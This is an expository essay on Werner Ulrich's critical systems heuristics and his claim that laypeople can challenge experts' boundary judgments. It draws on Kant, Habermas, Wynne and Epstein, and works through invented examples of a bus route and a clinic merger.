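# Ulrich's argument that people without expertise can challenge experts' boundary judgments

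## Plans, experts and the people affected by them

Critical systems heuristics (CSH) is a framework of questions for examining what a plan or claim takes for granted about relevant facts, values and people. Werner Ulrich, a social scientist and practical philosopher at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, published it in 1983. He argues that the people a plan will affect can challenge the experts behind it without matching their knowledge.

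In an ordinary case of the kind Ulrich addresses, a city's transport engineer proposes a new bus route. The engineer has passenger counts and a traffic model, and presents the route as the rational solution because it shortens the average journey by four minutes. At a public meeting, an eighty-year-old woman objects that the route drops the stop outside her building and that the next stop is at the bottom of a steep hill. She cannot check the passenger counts and does not know how the model works. If she calls the plan a bad one, the engineer can ask for figures she does not have, and most people in the room will conclude that she has described a private inconvenience and that the engineer has the better argument. Ulrich holds that she can still ask a question that the engineer's training gives no special authority to answer.

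Ulrich developed the framework at Berkeley, where he worked with C. West Churchman, an American philosopher and systems theorist, from 1976 to 1980. In a review that shares the title of Ulrich's book, *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning*, Elstob (1998) describes the book as owing much to Churchman. The first part of the book criticises Karl Popper's and Jürgen Habermas's accounts of rational discussion, the second argues for Ulrich's own approach, and the third applies that approach to two real plans, Stafford Beer's Project Cybersyn in Chile (1971–73) and a 1976 health plan for the Central Puget Sound region of the United States. Ulrich looked for values in the methods of the sciences and professions that contribute to a plan, as well as in the political decisions about it, where people expect to find them. Elstob reports that he did not accept the excuse that professionals merely supply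 tools for others to use.

### Claims and their boundaries

In *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, Ulrich uses the word "claim" for any assertion or suggestion that someone puts forward as relevant and valid. A claim may define a problem, propose a solution, set a measure of success or state what is morally right. For example, "The new route is an improvement" is a claim.

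An expert's claim depends on boundary judgments, which are choices about which facts, values and people count as relevant to it. For example, an engineer counts the minutes passengers spend aboard the bus and ignores the minutes they spend walking. For Ulrich, this is a boundary judgment even if the engineer never thought about it.

Together, the boundary judgments determine the claim's reference system, the context in which the claim has its meaning and for which its author asserts that it is valid. The engineer's reference system consists of present passengers on weekdays, from boarding to getting off. Within it, the four minutes may be correct. The woman is talking about door-to-door trips by people who live on the hill. She and the engineer could contradict each other without disagreeing about any measurement. In their chapter *Critical Systems Heuristics* (2020), Ulrich and Martin Reynolds,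 a practitioner of the framework, attribute much talking at cross purposes to such differences in reference systems.

Now suppose she asks why walking does not count. The engineer replies that the model measures time in the vehicle. When she asks why that model was chosen, the engineer says the ministry recommends it. When she asks why the ministry's measure should decide the matter for this hill, the engineer replies, "That is how we assess routes." Ulrich calls this point, where planners stop giving reasons for a design, the justification break-off. Reaching it does not discredit the planners. In comments on his 2022 post, *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, Ulrich argues that every claim has deficits of justification, and that its quality depends on how openly its author deals with them. The break-off still shows how far planners accept responsibility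 for a design's effects, and here the engineer accepts it for the ride but not for the passengers' walk.

The people around a plan fall into two groups, the involved and the affected. The involved take part as clients, decision-makers or experts. Here they are the commuters the faster route is meant to serve, the councillors who approve the funding, and the engineer. The affected, such as the woman and the owner of the newspaper kiosk beside the old stop, bear the plan's effects without taking part in it. One person can hold several of these roles, as when a councillor commutes on the same line.

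A witness speaks for those affected, including those who cannot speak for themselves. A district nurse, for example, acts as a witness when she tells the meeting about housebound patients on the hill and the carers who reach them by bus. Ulrich argues that future generations and non-human nature also need someone to argue their case. A weakness of the role is that anyone can claim to speak for others, so Ulrich and Reynolds make it part of the inquiry to ask on what basis a would-be witness does so.

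*Sidewalk and Toronto* (2019) puts a stricter limit on speaking for others. It applies the framework to Sidewalk Toronto, a smart-city development planned for that city's waterfront, where the researchers sat in on several of the planning sessions. They hold that only the people affected by a technology can legitimate what it does to their own lived experience. If that is right, a witness can object on behalf of the patients but cannot consent for them. The nurse may say that the new route harms them, but she has no authority to tell the council that they will put up with it.

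### Two senses of "partial"

Ulrich writes that every claim is partial in two senses. It covers only part of what someone could have considered, and it serves some parties better than others. The bus plan is partial in the first sense because it leaves out the walk to the stop. It is partial in the second because commuters gain four minutes while people on the hill lose their bus.

Planners cannot avoid being selective about what they consider, and this harms no one while a plan is only on paper. But Ulrich and Reynolds argue that selectivity turns into partiality once the plan becomes a basis for action, because some people will then have to live with what the planners left out.

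A claim can be partial in the first sense, by leaving something out, without being partial in the second, by favouring some parties over others. The engineer's model also leaves out the colour of the buses, for example, and probably nobody is worse off for it. Finding an omission is enough to establish partiality in the first sense, but establishing it in the second requires tracing who bears the effects of that omission. Ulrich and Reynolds allow for this by splitting the examination into two efforts. "Unfolding" means uncovering what a claim selects, and "questioning" means examining the consequences for the different parties and whether anyone could defend the selection to them. Questioning may require careful inquiry, at times with professional support, although they add that common knowledge is enough in many everyday cases.

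Ulrich disagreed with his teacher, Churchman, about how planners should deal with having to select what to consider. Churchman wanted them to "sweep in" more and more of the world until they approached a view of the whole system. Ulrich, who had worked as a policy analyst, came to see this as an endless task. A planner who includes the walk to the stop has still left out the kiosk, and after the kiosk there will be something else. Ulrich instead asked planners to be open about where they had stopped.

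### The triangle of boundary judgments, facts and values

Ulrich draws boundary judgments, facts and values as the corners of an "eternal triangle" and argues that a change in any one of them tends to change the other two. He therefore denies that planners can settle the boundaries first, then collect the facts, and leave the values to the council.

In the bus plan, for example, if the boundary moves so that a journey begins at the front door, new facts become relevant, such as how steep the hill is, how many people over seventy-five live on it, and whether the city clears ice from the pavement. Those facts can change what the council values. An average saving of four minutes seemed a fair measure of improvement when every passenger's trip was much the same. It seems less fair when the average hides a group of people who can no longer make the trip at all, and the council may come to care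 more about the worst journey than the average one. That new value moves the boundary again, because the council now has a reason to look for people who have already given up taking the bus and so do not appear in any passenger count.

The process can also start from a fact. In Ulrich and Reynolds's example of traffic policy, a person who learns something about how fuel consumption affects the climate may revise their idea of what would improve traffic. They point out that people constantly make such revisions without any method. Ulrich uses the term "systemic triangulation" for doing this deliberately, by considering facts, values and boundary judgments each in light of the other two.

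Ulrich takes the idea further than the bus example requires, because he argues that any partiality amounts to a boundary judgment. If planners agree that a side effect matters but miscalculate it, they have in effect excluded it from their reference system. This makes the concept very broad, perhaps too broad for his argument that laypeople can compete with experts over boundary judgments. A resident with no training could notice that the plan ignores walking, but she would find it much harder to notice a faulty coefficient in the traffic model, which is also a boundary matter on the wide definition. His argument is most plausible for choices about what a plan should take into account, and least plausible for errors in calculation.

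### The boundary questions

CSH has twelve questions to help people find boundary judgments. The questions are in four groups, which cover a claim's sources of motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. Each group has one question about a kind of person, one about that person's concerns, and one about the difficulty of reconciling the concerns. The table gives one question from each group, in simplified wording.

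| Group | "Is" form | "Ought" form |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the plan serve? | Whose interests should it serve? |
| Power | Who is able to change the measure of success? | Who should be able to change it? |
| Knowledge | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What should count as relevant knowledge? |
| Legitimacy | Who argues the case of those who cannot speak for themselves? | Who should argue it? |

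The first three groups concern those involved in a plan, and the last, which is largely Ulrich's own, concerns those affected by it. The first nine of Churchman's twelve planning categories correspond roughly to Ulrich's first nine. Churchman's final three invited reflection on what the systems approach as a whole means. Ulrich and Reynolds explain that CSH replaces these with questions about people who are affected by a specific plan but have no part in it.

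Each question has an "is" form and an "ought" form. The "is" questions ask which values the planners have actually built into the plan, whatever they say about it, so the two forms do not separate facts from values. The engineer would have to answer "passenger counts and the model" when asked what counts as relevant knowledge, but might well add what residents know about the hill in January when asked what should count. Ulrich expects the two answers to differ as a rule, and he treats each difference as a sign of an unresolved boundary issue. Ulrich and Reynolds have found that many groups find it easier to begin with the "ought" questions. Doing so also makes the evaluators state their own standards before they judge anyone else's plan.

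A resident at a public meeting may find these questions hard to use. One reader of the 2022 post, who had studied the framework for a master's project at the Open University, reported that the people she interviewed liked the idea but found the wording inaccessible to those who most need to question experts. Ulrich answered that a short version is enough for most people once they understand the intent, and that everyone should get basic practice in the method before leaving school. The reader's evidence comes from one student project, and Ulrich's from his own teaching experience. Even so, his reply implies that a resident must understand what a boundary judgment is, though she needs no knowledge of traffic engineering.

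### Two uses of boundary critique

Boundary critique is the systematic examination of boundary judgments, one's own or other people's. It does not identify the correct boundaries, and Ulrich denies that any method could. In his view, which boundaries should govern action is a question of legitimacy that democratic institutions have to decide once everyone can see the choices.

People can examine the boundary judgments behind their own claims. An engineer who did this before the meeting would ask whose journeys the average includes, try out other answers, and describe the route as an improvement for current weekday passengers. Ulrich calls this reflective practice. It leads to more modest claims, but it depends entirely on the engineer's willingness to do it. Ulrich observes that if boundary critique went no further, it would only be an appeal to those in control to be self-critical.

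The other use is to challenge the claims of people who take their boundary judgments for granted or try to impose them. Its guiding question is "Don't you claim too much?" The woman at the meeting might ask whether the four minutes include the walk up the hill. She can ask this without offering another figure or a better route, or showing that the plan is wrong. Her question succeeds if everyone in the room can see that the engineer made a choice and could have made a different one. In 1983 Ulrich called this the polemical employment of boundary judgments, adapting a phrase of Kant's, and his later texts call it emancipatory boundary critique. *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* (2019), which brings CSH into the design of software systems, bases the right to ask on what the people affected know and value about their situation. Ulrich bases it on a different and broader argument,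 that experts and laypeople are equals when it comes to boundary judgments because expert claims depend on such judgments just as much as everyone else's do.

The following sections cover this second use and test it on AI developers' claims about the safety of their systems. A developer can set out such a claim as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The claim's assurance scope is the set of harms, people, uses, settings and stages of development that it covers. The developer has to choose this scope, much as the engineer chose to start the clock when the passenger boards.

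## What Ulrich means by a polemical argument

Ulrich recommends "polemical" arguments to the public, taking the word from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where it has a narrow technical meaning. To employ something polemically is to use it in a dispute with an opponent, without trying to prove anything true by it. Norman Kemp Smith's English translation, which Ulrich cites in *Beyond methodology choice* (2003), has "employment" where we would say "use". This technical meaning differs from the everyday sense of a polemic as a hostile, often unfair attack.

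### Kant's defence against dogmatic denial

In this part of the book, Kant discusses what reason may do when it has nothing to check itself against. Experience tests claims about the natural world, and in mathematics an unfounded step shows up when someone tries to carry out the construction. Neither check is available for the claim that God exists or that the soul is immortal. Kant argues that reason needs a "discipline" there, meaning restraint against a constant temptation to overreach. Brian Chance, in *Kant and the Discipline of Reason*, reads the chapter as a set of rules meant to reduce, and perhaps eliminate, people's tendency to make judgments about objects beyond the senses.

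Kant opens his section on polemic by defending free criticism. He writes that reason has no dictatorial authority, and that its verdict is only ever the agreement of free citizens, each of whom must be free to object or even to veto. He then says that someone who stands before a judge has to submit to examination, while someone facing a fellow citizen who denies their claim as dogmatically as they assert it needs only to mount a defence.

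Kant uses "the polemical employment of pure reason" to mean this second activity, defending reason's propositions against dogmatic counter-propositions that deny them. The defender claims only that nobody can assert the opposite with certainty, or even with greater likelihood, and not that her own propositions are true. In Kant's terms, borrowed from property law, her title to them may be imperfect, but no one can ever prove it unlawful. Such a defence succeeds *kat' anthropon*, relative to the opponent, even though it would fail as a proof of the truth.

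One of Kant's examples concerns the soul. A critic points out that how well the mind works seems to depend on the state of the bodily organs, and concludes that the mind cannot outlive the body. Kant lets the believer reply that the body may be only a condition of our present, sensory thinking, and even a hindrance to purely spiritual thinking, in which case death would end the first and free the second. The believer neither has nor claims evidence for this hypothesis. The critic took the lack of any experience of a disembodied mind as proof that there could not be one, and so assumed that he had considered every possibility. The reply works because one coherent alternative is enough to show that he had not.

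Kant calls such hypotheses "leaden weapons", because no law of experience has hardened them, but he thinks them as good as anything the other side has. The person who uses one does not hold it as an opinion and drops it after using it to defeat the opponent's pretensions. But Kant adds that someone who presents objections to an assertion as proof of the opposite is just as presumptuous as the person who made the assertion.

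After defining the polemical employment of reason, Kant writes, "There is, therefore, properly speaking, no polemic in the field of pure reason." When two people argue about something neither can point to in experience, each can refute the other's proofs, but neither can establish a thesis and end the dispute. Kant compares them to the heroes of Valhalla, who cut each other down and rise to fight again. The way out is a critique of reason itself, which works like a court because it determines what reason is entitled to claim. He adds that we must always look for the opponent in ourselves, since the objections come from the nature of reason and would arise even if nobody voiced them.

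Kant does allow a rougher kind of argument against people who argue dogmatically and refuse to let any criticism moderate their claims. He sees no other course than to set one boast against another, in the hope of raising some doubt and making them willing to listen. He calls this sceptical polemic and would use it only against the dogmatist, who has no misgivings about his basic principles. It is meant to disconcert him and so bring him to self-knowledge, but it cannot decide what anyone is able to know.

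### What Ulrich keeps and what he changes

Robert Flood and Michael Jackson, systems researchers at the University of Hull, give the fullest early restatement of Ulrich's version in *Critical Systems Heuristics* (1991), an article that applies the framework to police strategy on knives in London. They attribute to Kant the view that an argument is polemical if someone uses it only to criticize a dogmatically asserted claim. In Ulrich's sense, a claim is dogmatic if a person asserts it as settled but cannot justify the boundary judgments it rests on.

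As Flood and Jackson describe the procedure, a person affected by a plan proposes a different boundary judgment, knowing that it expresses only a personal value judgment. The woman at the bus meeting might say that she would start the clock at her front door. Flood and Jackson argue that this is enough to show that the expert's proposal depends on a boundary judgment, and that his knowledge can neither justify that judgment nor refute hers. It also shows, they argue, that if he keeps defending the proposal by appealing to his expertise, he is using his boundary judgment dogmatically or cynically and so disqualifies himself.

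This is a loose report of Kant. He defines polemical reason as defending its own propositions, whereas Ulrich's citizen challenges someone else's. Flood and Jackson's wording fits Kant's remarks on sceptical polemic far better, since that kind of polemic aims to shake a dogmatist's confidence.

The woman's argument can be put in the form that Kant defined, however. A defence in Kant's sense consists entirely of showing that the opponent's denial lacks proof, so the defender does attack a claim, namely the denial. An engineer who presents a bus route as *the* rational solution implicitly denies that anything he left out could change that conclusion. The woman can then say that she is defending a proposition, that her walk counts, against someone who denies it and cannot prove the denial.

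The difference in subject matter is a harder problem for the analogy with Kant. Kant can be sure of a stalemate about God and the soul because no possible experience bears on them, and he says that reason needs no critique where experience can test its principles. But experience does bear on a bus route, since anyone can time the walk, measure the slope and count the people who have stopped travelling. Ulrich therefore needs a separate reason to think that the engineer cannot simply win, and his reason is the thesis that expertise cannot justify a boundary judgment. If that thesis is false of some boundary judgments, the analogy does not help the challenger with those.

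The speaker's attitude to her own suggestion also differs. Kant's believer discards the hypothesis after using it, whereas the woman on the hill really wants the walk to count and will still want it after the meeting. But she gives up the claim that everyone else must agree with her. She uses her judgment to show that the engineer had an option, not as a premise for concluding that the route is wrong. Here Ulrich stays close to Kant, who also forbids inferring the opposite conclusion from an objection.

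Finally, Kant speaks of an "equality of fortune" between the disputants, because neither has any knowledge of the matter in dispute. Ulrich begins with a meeting at which one side has the model, the data and the professional title. He confines Kant's equality to one kind of judgment and concedes that the parties are unequal in everything else. He is therefore adapting Kant's notion rather than applying it, and has to justify his argument without relying on Kant's authority.

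### From "polemical" to "emancipatory"

Ulrich used the older name in 1983 and 1987. By 2001 he was calling the same procedure "emancipatory boundary critique", in *Critically Systemic Discourse*, a paper for designers of information systems. His 2005 *Brief Introduction* does not use the word "polemical". Part of Kant's phrase remains in *A Mini-Primer of Critical Systems Heuristics*, reposted by a systems-thinking website in 2019, where Ulrich writes of an "emancipatory employment of systems thinking".

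The name changed, but the core of the argument did not. Both the 2001 paper and the 2005 introduction refer readers to the 1983 book for a fuller account of the emancipatory use, which Ulrich would hardly do if he had replaced its argument. The steps are also the same, from the layperson offering an openly subjective alternative to the expert losing the advantage his knowledge gave him. In 2005 Ulrich still describes the opponents as people who use boundary judgments "dogmatically".

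Flood and Jackson write of leaving planners "floundering" to prove the superiority of their judgments, but Ulrich's later examples, from 2005, are more diffident. He imagines a plan to introduce new crops or farming methods in the North Rupununi, a poor district in south-west Guyana. One resident says she is not sure who in the region will have the means and skills to adopt the new method, and asks whether the plan will serve only those who do. Another wonders whether people will want to earn a living this way, or will feel that it is not part of their cultural heritage. Neither speaker predicts what will happen or claims to know better than the specialists.

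Ulrich also gave the procedure a more conciliatory purpose. In the 2001 paper, he argues that people who trace a quarrel to their different reference systems can stop accusing each other of being irrational or having the facts wrong, and can at least agree about why they disagree. Flood and Jackson give a stricter requirement, that a plan is rational only once the involved and the affected have agreed on it. In 2005 Ulrich treats mutual understanding as a gain even without agreement. He may have changed his mind, or Flood and Jackson may have compressed a longer discussion. Either way, the difference concerns what should happen after a challenge and doesn't affect the form of the challenge.

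"Polemical" describes how the argument works, while the newer name, "emancipatory", describes whom Ulrich hopes it will help. The newer name avoids the suggestion of abuse, but it can give the impression that only the weaker party may argue this way. The procedure does not restrict it in this way. In the *Mini-Primer* Ulrich offers the new critical competence to the involved as well as to the affected, and a bus company has an equal right to ask a residents' association whose journeys its petition leaves out. Ulrich's 2003 paper likewise argues that the emancipatory orientation is part of the requirements of critical discourse and does not come from the practitioner's arbitrary "commitment". A boundary challenge may therefore favour whoever faces an undeclared assumption, and in public planning that will usually be the people without the staff and the models.

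### Attacking a person and criticising oneself

Suppose someone at the meeting calls out that the bus company paid for the engineer's study. This may be true, and the council may need to know it, but it is a remark about the engineer's motives. The question whether the four minutes include the walk is about his claim, and it would be just as good if his motives were pure. Anyone else who made the same claim would have to answer it.

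Kant's Greek phrase can be confusing on this point because its Latin counterpart is *ad hominem*, which now usually means an insult offered in place of an argument. Kant has an older sense in mind, in which an *ad hominem* argument works against a particular opponent because of what that opponent has asserted. He tells his readers to fight only with the weapons of reason, and he dismisses ridicule and boasting as child's play.

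Ulrich gives another reason to leave motives out of the argument when he lists how people come to rely on tacit assumptions: they may not see them, may see them but take them for granted, or may prefer not to disclose them. An outsider can seldom tell which, and she doesn't need to, since she would ask the same question in all three cases. Flood and Jackson come close to a personal attack when they say that an expert who keeps appealing to expertise may be acting "cynically", because that is a charge against his character. The argument doesn't need that charge, since it only has to show that an appeal to expertise doesn't justify the boundary judgment.

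In self-critical reflection, the person making a claim asks the same boundary questions about it. Flood and Jackson's account treats this as insufficient, because planners must also submit their designs to debate with witnesses. Kant, by contrast, wants teachers to expose students to the full force of the most alarming attacks on religion, so that they learn to answer them. The students also learn that the same attacks would defeat any speculative system they might want to build themselves. Similarly, if the residents at the bus meeting draw up their own route, the engineer can ask them who it leaves out, and they will have no special authority when they answer.

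### Habermas and the ideal speech situation

Ulrich developed his model partly in opposition to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how argument can make a decision rational. In Ulrich's summary of that account, an agreement justifies a claim only to the extent that the discussion approximated an "ideal speech situation". Few public meetings come close to this situation, in which influence, power and skill would be evenly distributed and all participants would be willing to yield only to the stronger argument.

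Ulrich names three obstacles. First, people rarely agree. Second, when they do agree, their agreement validates little if the conditions were far from ideal. At the bus meeting, some residents may have given in, and others may not have followed the discussion. Third, even a perfectly fair discussion has to stop at some point so that people can act, so it still rests on boundary judgments that no participant has justified.

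Ulrich therefore proposes to use discussion "as a means of critique only" and to give up the hope that it will validate anything. He keeps the ideal of complete justification as a standard, so that people can see how far every actual claim falls short of it.

Showing that boundaries are optional requires weaker conditions than justifying them, and this is the main support for Ulrich's view that his model works where Habermas's does not. The meeting could justify the engineer's boundaries only by giving everyone on the hill and along the route a fair chance to object, and then answering every objection. If the shy residents say nothing, the result is unsound and nobody may notice. But one alternative is enough to show that the boundaries are optional, and one person can supply it even if she speaks badly. Ulrich adds that such criticism depends on neither specific expertise nor specific institutional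 requirements. He wrote in 2001 that, to the best of his knowledge, no other model of discourse achieved this. Until then, systems designers had to choose between Habermas's framework, which he considers defensible but impracticable, and the conventional practice of applied science, which he considers practicable but indefensible.

A follower of Habermas could accept most of this without feeling refuted. Habermas describes what would entitle people to regard a conclusion as justified. Ulrich leaves that task to democratic institutions, which still leaves open how fair the discussion inside them has to be. He presents boundary critique as a way of making Habermas's ideal speech situation practical, and he does not reject the ideal itself.

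Ulrich counts a challenge as successful only when everyone concerned, and sometimes the wider public, can see that the expert made a choice without declaring it. For this to happen, somebody has to let the woman speak. Her listeners must also be able to recognise a choice when she points one out, although many of them arrived trusting the engineer and may go on trusting him. Ulrich is therefore right that a challenger doesn't need equal skill or knowledge, but his argument is weaker on power, because a chairman who never calls on her can prevent her from being heard.

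### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

Laypeople have corrected experts in other ways. In two well-known sociological studies of such corrections, they succeeded because they knew things the experts did not or learned what the experts knew.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, at first for three weeks and then indefinitely. Scientists had expected the contamination to fall quickly because caesium binds to clay soils. But the upland soils were acid and peaty, so plants could still absorb the caesium and the sheep kept eating it.

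The British sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their dealings with the scientists in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). Official advisers suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers knew hill sheep would not eat. They also suggested keeping the flocks in the valleys for longer, which would have used up grass that the farms needed later in the year. In one field trial, scientists spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would stop the caesium from reaching the sheep. The farmers objected that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition in pens. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the trial for much the same reason. Wynne concluded that the farmers distrusted the experts because they had watched them make confident statements about matters the farmers themselves understood, not because they were ignorant of science.

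The American sociologist Steven Epstein studied people who instead learned the science. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) follows AIDS activists in the United States in the late 1980s and early 1990s, many of whom began with no scientific training. They taught themselves the vocabulary of virology, immunology and clinical statistics until researchers had to take them seriously. They criticised drug trials that admitted only "clean" subjects, such as patients taking no other medicines. They argued that this was unfair to the people excluded and made the results of doubtful use for real patients, most of whom did take other medicines. Some established biostatisticians were already making similar arguments, and the activists allied themselves with them. Activists eventually gained seats and votes on committees that oversaw federally funded AIDS trials. Epstein also reports that the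 activists who had become experts grew apart from those who had not.

A boundary challenge requires neither kind of knowledge. If the farmers had been wrong about how sheep fare in pens, their objection would have failed. The woman's question about the walk contains no prediction, so it cannot fail in that way.

The cases partly overlap. A visitor with no experience of sheep could have asked whether the three-week forecast was made for soil like this. That would have been a very good boundary challenge, although it would not have shown that the forecast was wrong. The activists' complaint about "clean" subjects also contains a boundary challenge, since anyone can ask which patients a trial leaves out and whether its results will hold for them. But proposing a workable alternative took knowledge of trial design.

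Some knowledge also helps a challenger find a question worth asking. The woman asks about the walk because she has climbed the hill in January, and Ulrich's imagined resident in Guyana knows her neighbours, so she doubts that everyone can afford the new method. Ulrich is right that neither of them has to prove she has such knowledge before she speaks. A stranger without it would be equally entitled to ask questions, but could easily spend the evening on a minor one, such as the colour of the buses.

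## Whether expertise can justify a boundary judgment

When the woman on the hill asks whether the four minutes include her walk, the engineer might reply that his training tells him to leave it out. Ulrich's argument works only if that reply fails. The first half of the argument has three steps:

1. Every claim that a plan is an improvement rests on boundary judgments.
2. No body of expert knowledge can show that those judgments are the right ones.
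3. On boundary judgments, therefore, experts have no advantage over other people.

Ulrich doesn't number his steps, but he gives reasons for each. He concludes that experts have no advantage in justifying boundary judgments, and he bases everything he says about how laypeople can challenge a plan on this conclusion.

### Why a claim of improvement needs boundaries

Ulrich bases premise 1 on what it means to call something an improvement. The American philosopher Charles Peirce held in 1878 that the meaning of an idea consists in the practical effects we expect of it. Ulrich applies this to plans, so a claim means the difference that acting on it would make. Anyone who calls a plan an improvement is therefore making a claim about all its effects taken together. But effects keep spreading, and Ulrich thinks the task of following them all is endless, as his disagreement with Churchman showed.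 Anyone who calls the plan an improvement must therefore have stopped following its effects at some point.

Stopping too early can lead to what systems theorists call sub-optimisation, in which planners improve one part of a system but make the whole worse. For example, a hospital can shorten its waiting list by sending patients back to family doctors who have no room for them. Ulrich therefore compares two reference systems for the same plan. One is the context its designers had in mind, and the other, which he calls the context of application, includes everyone the plan may affect. He advises planners to consider both, because each helps them see the limits of the other.

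Premise 1, that every plan rests on boundary judgments, may be true only because Ulrich defines the term so widely that even a miscalculation counts as a boundary judgment. On that definition nobody could produce a counterexample, since a plan without boundary judgments would have to take account of everything and get all of it right. The premise would then mean little more than that no plan is perfect, which the engineer could accept without doing anything differently.

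As a general statement, premise 1 is close to empty. It implies only that people who look for boundary judgments will find some, so anything informative has to come from what they find. Becker, in *Critical Systems Thinking and Design*, thinks that the visible judgments about what is in scope matter less than the ones that normally stay implicit, such as who may speak on an issue and what counts as valid knowledge of it. Someone who discovers that a health plan assumes every patient has a car has learned something specific, and the planners could have assumed otherwise. Many such discoveries will still be trivial. A boundary judgment deserves attention when replacing it with another that somebody could seriously defend would change the verdict on the plan. Ulrich comes close to this test when he asks how different a claim would look with other boundaries.

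The wide definition is a bigger problem for premise 3, because it would imply that laypeople can judge even the coefficients of a traffic model as well as experts can. To avoid that, Ulrich needs a narrower definition, in which a boundary judgment is a choice about what to count and doesn't include mistakes in counting it. Premise 1 still holds under this definition, because anyone who ends an analysis somewhere has made such a choice.

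### A merger of two clinics

In this invented example, a health authority plans to merge two clinics on a new site beside the main road. The move shortens the journey by 3 minutes a visit for 40,000 townspeople and lengthens it by 45 minutes for 2,000 people in outlying villages. For simplicity, everyone makes one visit a year.

According to the authority's report, which covers only the town, the merger saves 120,000 minutes. A villager objects that the report leaves out her journey. The analyst adds the villages, whose residents lose 90,000 minutes in total, and finds that the merger still saves 30,000 minutes. This result does not settle her objection. If the authority had a rule that no group of residents may lose more than 30 minutes a visit, the plan would fail, however many townspeople gained from it.

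| What the authority counts | Calculation | Is the merger an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Townspeople only | 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 minutes saved | Yes |
| Everyone, with all minutes equal | 120,000 − 90,000 = 30,000 minutes saved | Yes |
| Everyone, with lost minutes counting double | 120,000 − 180,000 = 60,000 weighted minutes lost | No |
| Everyone, with no group to lose more than 30 minutes | Villagers lose 45 minutes each | No |
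| Completed visits only, if 500 villagers stop going | 120,000 − 67,500 = 52,500 minutes saved | Yes |

The multiplications, the subtractions and the comparison of 45 with 30 are arithmetic, and anyone who disputes them is mistaken. The figures of 3 and 45 minutes are measurements, which could be wrong, and the analyst is better placed than the villager to check them.

The remaining steps are judgments. Somebody decided to measure travel time, whether to include the villages in the sum, and that a minute saved in the town makes up for a minute lost in a village. If the authority wants to limit losses, it has to choose the limit, and a limit of 50 minutes would let the plan through. The analyst can work out what follows from each choice, including that the total turns negative once a lost minute counts for more than one and a third saved minutes. But he can't calculate how much a lost minute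 ought to count.

In the bottom row, the journey is so long that 500 villagers stop going to the clinic. Their 22,500 lost minutes disappear from the total, so the merger looks better than it did when they were still making the trip. An analyst who counts only completed visits would get this result even with correct arithmetic.

### Why no theory supplies the right boundaries

For premise 2, Ulrich argues that boundary judgments depend on assumptions about facts and values that people can always question, so no way of bounding a context is objectively right or necessary. An expert who appeals to a body of knowledge has already assumed that it is the relevant one. If the analyst defends travel time by citing transport economics, a nurse can ask why the analyst should rely on that field when public health might support a different judgment. The analyst then needs a reason that doesn't come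 from transport economics. Ulrich draws on Churchman for the related point that no design for an information system can guarantee its own results.

Ulrich and Reynolds give a broader reason. They hold that all our knowledge takes the form of maps, and that we can't test a map by comparing it with the situation it describes, because our idea of that situation is another map. They conclude that nobody can claim to have the only right map, though people can still argue reasonably about how their maps differ and what those differences imply for everyone concerned.

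This reason is too broad, because it would also rule out testing factual claims. A driver who reaches a river and finds no bridge where her road map shows one has learned that the map is wrong. If no such test were possible, the villager's 45 minutes would be as poorly founded as the analyst's boundaries. But driving can't show her whether the map should have included bus stops, because that depends on who will use it and for what. Ulrich needs only this difference between an accurate map and a suitable one, so he can leave the general theory of knowledge aside.

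### When an omission makes no difference

Experts nevertheless routinely justify exclusions, often conclusively. For example, a structural engineer ignores the weight of the paint on a bridge, and nobody thinks this is a value judgment on which the public should have a say.

Suppose a resident complains that the clinic study left out the time people will spend looking for a parking space. The analyst has observed similar sites and found that parking adds at most half a minute to a visit. Even if all 42,000 residents lost the full half minute, the saving would fall by 21,000 minutes, to 9,000. This upper limit shows that the omission can't reverse the result, even though the analyst doesn't know how long parking actually takes, and it is stronger evidence than a layperson's hunch about parking.

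Premise 2, as stated, is false in such cases. But they damage Ulrich's argument less than they seem to, because the analyst has shown only that parking can't make the *total* negative. If the authority cares about the largest loss, the total is irrelevant. A few disabled patients may also find no space they can use and go home, which an average of half a minute wouldn't show. The analyst has justified ignoring parking only if the authority judges the merger by total minutes, and his knowledge of parking gives the authority no reason to use that measure.

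In many disputes, though, everyone accepts the condition. For example, engineers and the public both want a bridge to stay up. The expert's conditional statement is then enough to settle the boundary in practice. Ulrich could correctly answer that the expert also relied on an agreement about what matters, which expertise did not supply, but this leaves a layperson with nothing to challenge. Ulrich's argument has force only where people disagree about the measure, or would disagree if someone pointed it out to them.

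Experts can also show that a boundary is wrong by the planners' own standard. If the authority wants fewer deaths from heart attacks but has ignored ambulance times, an emergency doctor can show that the plan may fail to achieve this. Flood and Jackson complain that Ulrich neglects this kind of reasoning about what is possible and which means are efficient, although they allow that this may be only a matter of emphasis. They argue that rational action depends on it as much as on deciding what we ought to do. For instance, if a villager proposes keeping both clinics open, a manager who knows that the region can't recruit enough nurses for two has a good reason to object that isn't a value judgment.

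Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. No expert knowledge can show that a boundary judgment is the right one *unless people have already chosen what matters*.

### Choices of value, choices of fact and mixed choices

How much this qualification weakens Ulrich's argument depends on how many boundary judgments are technical. He would resist sorting them into factual and evaluative ones. In his 2005 introduction, Ulrich points out that a person who says "I don't think fact B is relevant" is really saying which facts ought to count, so even a selection of facts has a normative side. This is a good account of what selections contain, but whether experts have an advantage also depends on what would settle a disagreement about a selection.

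The analyst and the villager could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether small gains to 40,000 people make up for large losses to 2,000, because that is a question of value. They could settle by measurement whether parking time could reverse the total, since that is a question of fact.

Many choices depend on both facts and aims. An authority that uses travel time to measure access to health care assumes something about how distance affects attendance, which epidemiologists can study, and something about what access is for. People who worry mainly about emergencies need different evidence from people who worry about routine check-ups. Similarly, evidence that attendance drops sharply after half an hour would be an excellent reason for the 30-minute limit if the authority wants to keep people coming, but a poor one if it wants to treat town and village alike.

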